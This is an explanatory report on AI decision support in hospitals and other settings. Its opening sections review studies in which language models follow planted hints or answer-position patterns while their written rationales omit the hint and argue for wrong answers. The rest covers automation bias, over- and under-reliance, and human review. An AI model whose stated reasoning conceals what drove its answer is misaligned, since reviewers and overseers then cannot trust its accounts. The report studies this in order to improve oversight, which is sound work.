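Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the rationales contained no mention of the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

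In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied the test to models trained to reason at length. When one of six kinds of hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Rationales that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a panel shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign of candour.

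Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, not counting a hint that only reordered the options. A language model judged that 69.7% of the rationales in these cases acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was largely unrelated to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

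### Disagreement over the rates

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, then applied other methods to the same 10,276 cases. One method searched each rationale for 38 text patterns and sent any without a match to a panel of three language models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and the gap was much larger for some kinds of hint.

| What the hint tells the model | Single judge | Patterns, then panel |
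|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods differ mainly in whether mentioning the hint is enough to count as acknowledging it. A rationale might mention the professor's view and then claim to reach the same answer independently. A pattern search counts that as acknowledgement, while the single judge was supposed to count it only if the rationale presented the hint as a reason. The choice of method also changes how models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so there is no independent standard for deciding which method is right.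 If a sales brochure claims that a model's explanations are 95% faithful, a hospital should ask how that figure was measured.

When scored by the single judge, models were least likely to acknowledge the hint about an earlier answer. This matters on a hospital ward, where a model that assesses a patient every hour may have its own previous recommendation in the record.

The rates also depend on which text the researchers read. In a related analysis of 10,506 cases, Young searched the thinking text and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared only in the thinking text, and in 0.5% only in the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the words appeared in the thinking text in 93% of cases and in the answer in none. These figures are rough, because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for reasons unrelated to the hint. But the gap is large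 enough that a hospital should store the thinking text, if the provider supplies it, as well as the visible answer.

### Whether an omission makes a rationale unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object that the planted-hint test confuses an incomplete rationale with an unfaithful one. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large computation. They found that many rationales that failed the test had still affected the answer. In many of their experiments, replacing the whole rationale with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases.

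They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the rationale. Let $p(x, r)$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading question $x$ and rationale $r$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, and $r_h$ the rationale that the model writes after reading the hint. Then

direct effect $= p(x_h, r) - p(x, r)$

indirect effect $= p(x, r_h) - p(x, r)$

For example, suppose the probability is 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 with only the hint added to the question, and 0.40 with only the rationale swapped. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.30. When only the rationale is swapped, the question doesn't contain the hint, so the hint can affect the answer only through the rationale it led the model to write.

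Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect with the professor hint in all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions, even though the rationales did not mention the professor. Their automated judge detected only 31% of mentions. They repeated some of their other tests on rationales that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

Sampling more rationales for the same question sometimes revealed the hint. With 16 rationales, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one small model but below 50% for the other two models. For the less conversational kinds of hint, extra rationales made little difference.

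This is a good reason not to dismiss rationales, but it is less reassuring for a review panel. Suppose a doctor's note reading "doing well, home tomorrow" led the model to describe the patient's breathing as steady, which led it to recommend routine observation. The rationale would have helped cause the recommendation, but a panel that read only the rationale would not learn about the note.

### Changing the steps

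Another test changes the rationale instead of the question. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, start with a question that a model has answered correctly. They alter one step of the rationale, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7 or inserting a confident false claim, then delete everything after it and make the model continue. If the model still reaches the right answer, the altered step did not determine it. If the model follows the false step to a wrong answer, that answer depended partly on the written text.

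| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The figures are the rates at which each model followed the false step to a wrong answer. Gemma and Llama did so more often on harder tasks. The kind of alteration explains little of this increase, because Gemma's rate rose to 64.5% when Jia and Mu changed numbers in difficult arithmetic problems. DeepSeek's model, which was trained specifically for reasoning, mostly recovered from the errors.

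Some answers on the hard tasks were marked wrong by mistake. In a random sample that two people checked by hand, Gemma's rate for hard reasoning was 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. It was still higher than the 15% for general knowledge and 0% for school mathematics. All three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

The results suggest that a false statement in the rationale is more worth investigating when the case was difficult for the model. If the model could have answered easily without the rationale, the error may not have affected the answer. The test doesn't show whether the rationale accurately describes the model's internal computation, since a model can ignore an accurate account of how it reached an answer.

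### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Each model had to quote the part of the question that supported each step of its reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

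This may understate how much the evidence mattered. If a case contains four signs of pneumonia, a model can still give the right diagnosis after any one is deleted, just as the earlier alarm needs only one of two signs. Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions turned wrong answers into right ones at a higher rate than the reverse, which they see as likely evidence that the rationales were unfaithful. But the models had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly before the deletions, and overall accuracy fell slightly afterward.

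The hint test gave clearer results. When the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned the hint. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned it about half the time, but followed it about as often as the others did. The position trick from 2023 had almost no effect on any of the models, so that weakness may have become less common.

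Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in questions given to language models. In one question, they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across 11 models, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor, judging by a word search, the rationale.

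Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found that keeping the original answer was defensible in 98.5% of them. The rationales are harder to justify, because only 10.5% mentioned the new detail. A model might have considered the detail without repeating its wording, so the researchers also used a language model to judge by meaning, which gave 74.3% instead of 72.9%.

Xu and colleagues also altered the rationales themselves, and accuracy barely changed. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell by less than one percentage point, although the same model often followed false steps in Jia and Mu's tests. The results probably differ because many of Xu and colleagues' alterations were milder, such as deleting a step, while Jia and Mu inserted false claims. Neither result is a general measure of how much a model relies on its rationale.

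Exam questions also differ greatly from work on a hospital ward at night. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field. It found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal representations.

Driving models have a similar problem. Some write a sentence about the scene and output a path for the car, but *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a coherent sentence may not have caused the manoeuvre. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replace the sentence with one from another scene, such as an instruction to slow down for speed bumps, and see whether the path changes.

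### What a review panel can infer

A rationale is useful to a panel if it helps predict what the model would do with different inputs. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, measure faithfulness this way. Another model reads the rationale and tries to predict the first model's answer to an altered question. Training for this made rationales better at revealing planted hints, with a gain of 35 points on a score that combines hits and false alarms, but the gain was only 2 points for more general changes to the question. Larger models were no more faithful before the training, so a hospital can't assume that a bigger model will give more faithful rationales.

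The panel can use the same idea. The rationale in the ward case implies that a fever would have mattered, so the panel can rerun the model with a higher body temperature. It should also change details the rationale leaves out, such as the doctor's note. It should run each version more than once, because answers can vary between runs. The results might look like this.

| Change to the record | Runs recommending routine observation |
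|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| Temperature 38.6 instead of 37.0 | 19 of 20 |
| Doctor's note removed | 5 of 20 |
| Both changes | 0 of 20 |

In this invented example, the note had a large effect, but the rationale did not mention it. The temperature also mattered, but the note masked almost all of its effect. A panel that tested only the stated reasons might therefore have concluded that nothing in the record made much difference.

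If the panel asked the model weeks later why it recommended routine observation, the model would generate a new rationale from whatever text the panel gave it. The addition example shows that such an account can be convincing but wrong, so asking the model is no substitute for these tests.

The stored text is much better evidence of what the operator was told, if the log also shows that the text reached the screen. In this version of the case, the phrase "temperature normal" did not warn the nurse that the reading was old, whatever part it played in the model's computation.

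## How operators come to trust too much or too little

A stored screen shows what the nurse could read at 02:00, but not how much the nurse relied on it. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Each has its own rate:

- The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow.
- The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that operators reject.

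To calculate either rate, someone has to find out later which recommendations were right. Overall agreement is much easier to count, because it only requires comparing the recommendations with what operators did. But it may not reveal either rate. In this invented example, a model gives each of two operators 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, of 80 | 76 | 64 |
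| Wrong recommendations followed, of 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% |

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and each decision has only two options, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation means making the right choice. Operator A follows 76 of the right recommendations and 4 of the wrong ones. Operator B follows 80% of the recommendations whether they are right or wrong. A makes 92 right decisions and B makes 68, fewer than the 80 B would have made by always following the model. A manager who looked only at how often each operator agreed with the model would rate the two equally.

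An operator can also agree with a wrong recommendation without having relied on it, because people make some of the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain interviewed simulated patients while an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested diagnoses. The doctors could see the suggestions in about half of the 260 consultations. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they could not. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 56%, which includes mistakes the doctors would have made anyway, but in a study this small even that difference could be due to chance.

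### How trust forms

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in hospitals, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of error it leads to, which are errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. If the invented nurse overlooked a worsening patient because no alert came, that was an error of omission.

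Operators often trust a model because it has been right before, which is reasonable up to a point. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that the first 20 recommendations an operator sees are all correct. Operators may also never learn of an error. If a patient recovers despite a warning sign that the model missed, the recommendation will look right.

Operators with heavy workloads may have to trust outputs because they don't have time to check them. Suppose a nurse has 12 patients, each with a new score every hour, and needs ten minutes to check a score against the chart and the patient. Checking each hour's scores would take two hours, so the nurse has to take most of them on trust. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, that people defer more to outputs that are harder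 to check. The effort also depends on the kind of output. A doctor can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI assistance has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

Operators may trust a language model more because it writes fluently. NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises research for doctors, calls the danger of plausible-sounding errors a "fluency trap". The worry is sensible, but Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias more likely.

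False alarms reduce trust, and operators who receive many of them may start to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alert fatigue. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Staff on the same ward can easily ignore such a model's alerts, which would usually have been right in this case, and also take the absence of an alert as reassurance, which would have risked missing a case.

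A single memorable error can also destroy trust in a good model. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In their 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies describe it as the opposite of automation bias.

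### Experiments with wrong advice

In a well-known experiment on over-reliance in medicine, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that the researchers had invented but attributed to a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that when the suggestion was wrong instead of right, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These figures don't measure how often radiologists copied a wrong suggestion, because the scale has several categories and a radiologist could choose a different wrong one.

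Another experiment in the same review is closer to the invented ward because it tested the effect of missing prompts. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen cases with many errors.

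Doctors can trust a language model too much even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group that saw the original recommendations, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones averaged about 28 points. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether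 it helped.

Experience seems to offer some protection, though studies differ on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some with false AI markings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the markings, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gap between clinicians using a tool that suggests autism diagnoses. When the tool was wrong, trainees decided correctly 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. But the paper's percentages imply that these figures represent only four and six decisions, respectively.

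The word "automation" may also be slightly misleading. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert.

### When doctors resist bad advice

An experiment in a more realistic setting found much less over-reliance among doctors. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis and received dose recommendations for fluid and for a drug that raises blood pressure. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the system from giving the recommended dose automatically.

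Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If safe recommendations count as right and unsafe ones as wrong, the over-reliance rate is 17% and the under-reliance rate is 29%. Safe and right aren't quite the same, because nobody knows the best dose for sepsis and a physician might have good reason to prefer another safe one. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which made them easier to spot. The physicians' own prescriptions were less reassuring, because they moved towards the recommended dose by a similar proportion whether it was safe or not.

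In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 US critical care physicians on hard cases of the kind in which an AI system had performed poorly. Always following the system's recommendations would have given the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, which was better than the recommendations alone but not necessarily better than they would have done without any. Those who received a less prescriptive form of advice did so in only 42.9%, so making the advice less prescriptive did not make it safer. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a weak but definite recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

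These experiments contain far more errors than a hospital would normally tolerate, and in several the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

| Experiment | Source of the wrong advice | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists, mammograms | Invented by the researchers | 12 of 40 |
| 44 physicians, written cases | ChatGPT's answers with planted errors | 3 of 6 |
| 38 physicians, simulated intensive care | Invented by the researchers | 2 of 6 |
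| 21 clinicians, autism records | Real tool, on cases chosen to include its errors | 10 of 42 |
| 228 physicians, sepsis decisions | AI recommendations for hard cases | About two thirds not the best treatment |

A high error rate in a study exaggerates the total harm a hospital should expect, because staff using a good model rarely receive wrong advice. But it may understate the over-reliance rate. Someone who has just noticed two errors in six recommendations will probably check the next one carefully, whereas a nurse whose model is wrong once in 200 has little reason to be suspicious.

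Some evidence of over-reliance comes from ordinary care, where nobody planted errors. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms on which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, well below what the mammogram experiment might suggest, and patients were given unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

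### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the clearest test of under-reliance, at Copenhagen's emergency call centre. A model analysed call audio and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Over 16 months it processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed arrests.

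| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly identified as not arrests | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Most of the model's alerts were false alarms because arrests are rare, even though it correctly classified 97.4% of calls without an arrest. In every 100,000 calls there were about 657 arrests, of which the model recognised 558. It also raised a false alarm for 2.6% of the remaining 99,343 calls, or about 2,583. So 558 of its 3,141 alerts, about 18%, were correct.

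When the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest during an emergency call, the researchers randomly showed the alert to the dispatcher or hid it. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They started instructions for chest compressions in 65% of these calls with the alert and 62% without it.

These percentages are weak evidence that the dispatchers ignored the model. The comparison included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of those, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial by assuming a ten-point difference.

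The timing is better evidence. Dispatchers recognised an arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared in calls where it was hidden. The conspicuous message on the main screen therefore made almost no difference to their speed. If they had acted on every alert immediately, they would have recognised these arrests about 20 seconds earlier, and would also have recognised 22 arrests that they missed.

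Nobody has studied why the dispatchers responded this way. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests that they may have lacked training or trust and worried about sending ambulances to false alarms. The model's alerts also came without explanations, so the dispatchers could not tell whether an alert was right.

The dispatchers' caution may have been reasonable. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that obeying every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more cardiac arrests, but also to send 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is about 28 ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, and a 2.7% increase in such dispatches. Many cities would accept this, but the emergency service should make that decision so that a dispatcher does not have to make it in the middle of a call.

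Hospital figures on unanswered alerts need similarly careful interpretation. Most DeepCARS alarms led to no clinical intervention, but staff rightly dismissed some as false alarms and may have responded to others by checking the patient and finding nothing to treat. Medication warnings allow a rough estimate of under-reliance. If the overrides that Nanji and colleagues checked were representative, the doctors in that study wrongly overrode about 23.5% of all warnings and accepted about 50%. Even if all the accepted warnings were right, the doctors overrode 23.5 / (50 + 23.5), or about 32%, of the correct warnings.

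### Whether explanations help

Experiments have mostly failed to find that explanations keep operators from trusting too much or too little. In principle they could, because an operator who sees a bad reason should reject the recommendation, and one who sees a good reason should accept it.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without any AI, and it changed when they saw the predictions.

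| Predictions shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not significantly change the harm from the biased model. Given the uncertainty in the result, they could have improved accuracy by up to 7.2 points, but even that would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than with no AI.

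*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses for patients with sepsis. An AI recommendation shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour. When the recommendation came with a list of the most influential variables, much like a set of reason codes, the shift was 85. The list didn't change how much the doctors relied on the AI, but because there is no agreed correct dose, the study can't show whether they relied on it too much or too little.

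The doctors' opinions of the explanations were also unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital that tests a new display by asking staff whether they find it useful may therefore learn little about how it affects their decisions.

Eye-tracking in the simulated ward suggests why explanations may not help physicians catch errors. Half of the physicians wore glasses that successfully recorded where they looked. Festor and colleagues report that these physicians looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but did not look more at the explanations, the monitor or the chart when a recommendation was unsafe. They seem to have noticed that a dose was strange and judged it from what they already knew.

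Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, have had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

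Some studies have found that explanations help. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is one, but its participants saw only correct advice. An explanation that makes people follow advice more often will always look helpful in such a test, but it might also increase over-reliance when the advice is wrong.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with either no help or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Some of the advice was wrong, but radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were still 12.2 points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses brought no significant improvement.

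Part of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the top entry in its list. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this also removes the cases where the model's help mattered most.

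The radiologists' over-reliance rates fit this reading. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. The sets of cases differ slightly, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped them recognise errors. With the ranked list, they followed the wrong top diagnosis 80% of the time. Doctors know such lists from their own work, and the radiologists may have taken this one as evidence that the model had already considered the alternatives.

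### Trust without a cue

When nothing distinguishes right recommendations from wrong ones, an operator can only choose how often to follow the model overall. If the operator follows a share $q$ of all recommendations, then

over-reliance rate $= q$

under-reliance rate $= 1 - q$

If an operator can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, the over-reliance and under-reliance rates add up to 100%, as they do for Operator B in the first table. Suppose a hospital tells B to be more sceptical after a death, and B now follows 60% of recommendations instead of 80%. The over-reliance rate falls from 80% to 60%, but the under-reliance rate rises from 20% to 40%. Operator A's rates add up to only 25%, because A can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

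Trust can change in this general way even when people see the model's output in detail. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave radiographers and students heatmaps and diagnoses from a real model that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Participants trusted the model less by the end than at the start, which was a sensible response to its weak performance. Its feedback generally improved their accuracy when it was right, but not when it was wrong.

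Operators usually have some cues from outside the model. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, and an experienced radiologist can recognise a normal blood vessel that software has marked as an aneurysm. Opacity matters most when these cues are weak, which is often when a hospital most wants the model's help. A score of 0.18, unlike the points table, gives no hint that someone mistyped a reading.

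A useful cue therefore has to vary with the chance that a particular recommendation is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training, who could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers averaged the judgements of three other language models to get this rating. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others.

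The result is promising because the light showed physicians where to look without explaining how ChatGPT had reached its answer. But the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. Other language models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green and might make over-reliance worse.

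Some cues are much simpler. In the hypothetical nurse example, a flag on the old temperature would have marked this score as less trustworthy than others, without revealing anything about the network.

Before judging the nurse, the review panel could also measure how nurses across the ward rely on the model. Suppose the hospital's records contain 1,000 recommendations of routine observation, and ten of those patients deteriorated soon afterwards. Nurses called a doctor anyway for three of the ten and for 27 of the other 990. They agreed with the model in 97% of cases, but the under-reliance rate was 2.7% (27 of 990) and the over-reliance rate was 70% (seven of ten). Ten cases are too few for a precise rate, and some of those ten recommendations may have been reasonable given the data available to the model at the time. But if seven in ten such patients got no call, the panel should ask what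 information the ward's staff had and how much time they had to act on it before treating this nurse's decision as a personal lapse.

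## What human review can and cannot catch

A hospital that buys a model knowing it will sometimes be wrong usually counts on its staff to catch the errors. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve, or can stop, what the model recommends. That person's job varies widely from one arrangement to another, and some arrangements give them almost no chance of noticing a mistake.

### What the reviewer sees and can change

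| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time available | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The recommendation and the record behind it | Until the person decides, though other work is waiting | Everything, since nothing happens without approval |
| Right of veto | Notice of what the system will do | Until the system acts | Only whether it goes ahead |
| Supervision of a running system | The road, the patient or a live display | Often a few seconds, without warning | Can take over or stop the system |
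| Independent judgement first | The patient or the record, but not yet the advice | As long as a full assessment takes | Their own conclusion, before and after seeing the advice |
| Remote assistance | A question from the system and whatever its sensors transmit | Little, because a vehicle is waiting | Only the answer to the question |

Under an approval rule, a model's recommendation has no effect until the nurse confirms it, while under a veto rule it takes effect unless the nurse objects. Suppose a recommendation arrives at 02:00, when the nurse is helping another patient and doesn't see it. Under the veto rule it still takes effect, and the log looks the same as if the nurse had read it and agreed.

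A review panel has to find out whether the system's recommendation needed human approval or would take effect unless someone vetoed it. In the hypothetical case, a nurse clicked "confirm" at 02:06. If routine observation would have continued without that click, the nurse had only a veto, even though the click looks like approval.

People supervising a running system have the least time to react. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels about 83 metres if the driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking.

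Some planned systems allow no human intervention. Under EASA's classification of AI systems in aviation, a person can override the decisions of a level 3A system but not those of a level 3B system. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a flight school's head of training as saying that the agency does not expect to approve any 3B system until 2050.

### When review adds errors

For a decision with two options, simple arithmetic shows whether review reduces the number of errors. Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $q$ the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and $r$ the share of its right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. So $q$ is 100% minus the over-reliance rate, and $r$ is the under-reliance rate. After review,

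total error $= e(1-q) + (1-e)r$

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but overrides 3% of its correct recommendations. The combined error rate is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 5.35%, which is worse than the model alone. In 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer removes 25 errors and adds 28 or 29.

Review lowers the total only if

$q/r > (1-e)/e$

Human review reduces errors only if the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches, divided by the share of right ones they override, exceeds the model's ratio of right to wrong recommendations. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, that threshold is 19, so a reviewer whose ratio is about 17 adds errors. The threshold rises as models improve. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, the threshold is 99, and a reviewer who overrides 3% of right recommendations would add errors even if they caught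 every mistake.

In Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, physicians would have stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. If every stopped safe dose counts as an error, review at those rates reduces wrong decisions only if more than 26% of recommended doses are unsafe.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations of routine observation, nurses called a doctor for three of the ten patients who deteriorated, and for 27 who turned out not to need one. By the formula, review raised the number of errors from 10 to 34. But it also got help to three patients in danger, with nine unnecessary calls for each. That is worthwhile if missing a deteriorating patient is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary call, and most hospitals would probably say it is.

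The hospital should make this comparison before it assigns the review. If it wants nurses to call a doctor freely, it has to accept many unnecessary calls and provide enough doctors to answer them.

### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026 a reviewer appears to have turned a right decision into a wrong one. An empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, had stopped for a school bus that was loading children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, but there was no crash.

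The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. The assistant does not drive the vehicle. In this case, the software had already stopped the car, as Texas law required, when the assistant gave a wrong answer. The car then illegally passed the bus.

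The report leaves the probable cause open and does not explain the assistant's answer. A full review would need the images on the assistant's screen, the time the assistant had, and the rule for how much weight the software gave to the reply. If the car's cameras had detected the flashing lights, the designers could have made the car wait for a second opinion before moving. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so drivers at the scene did no better.

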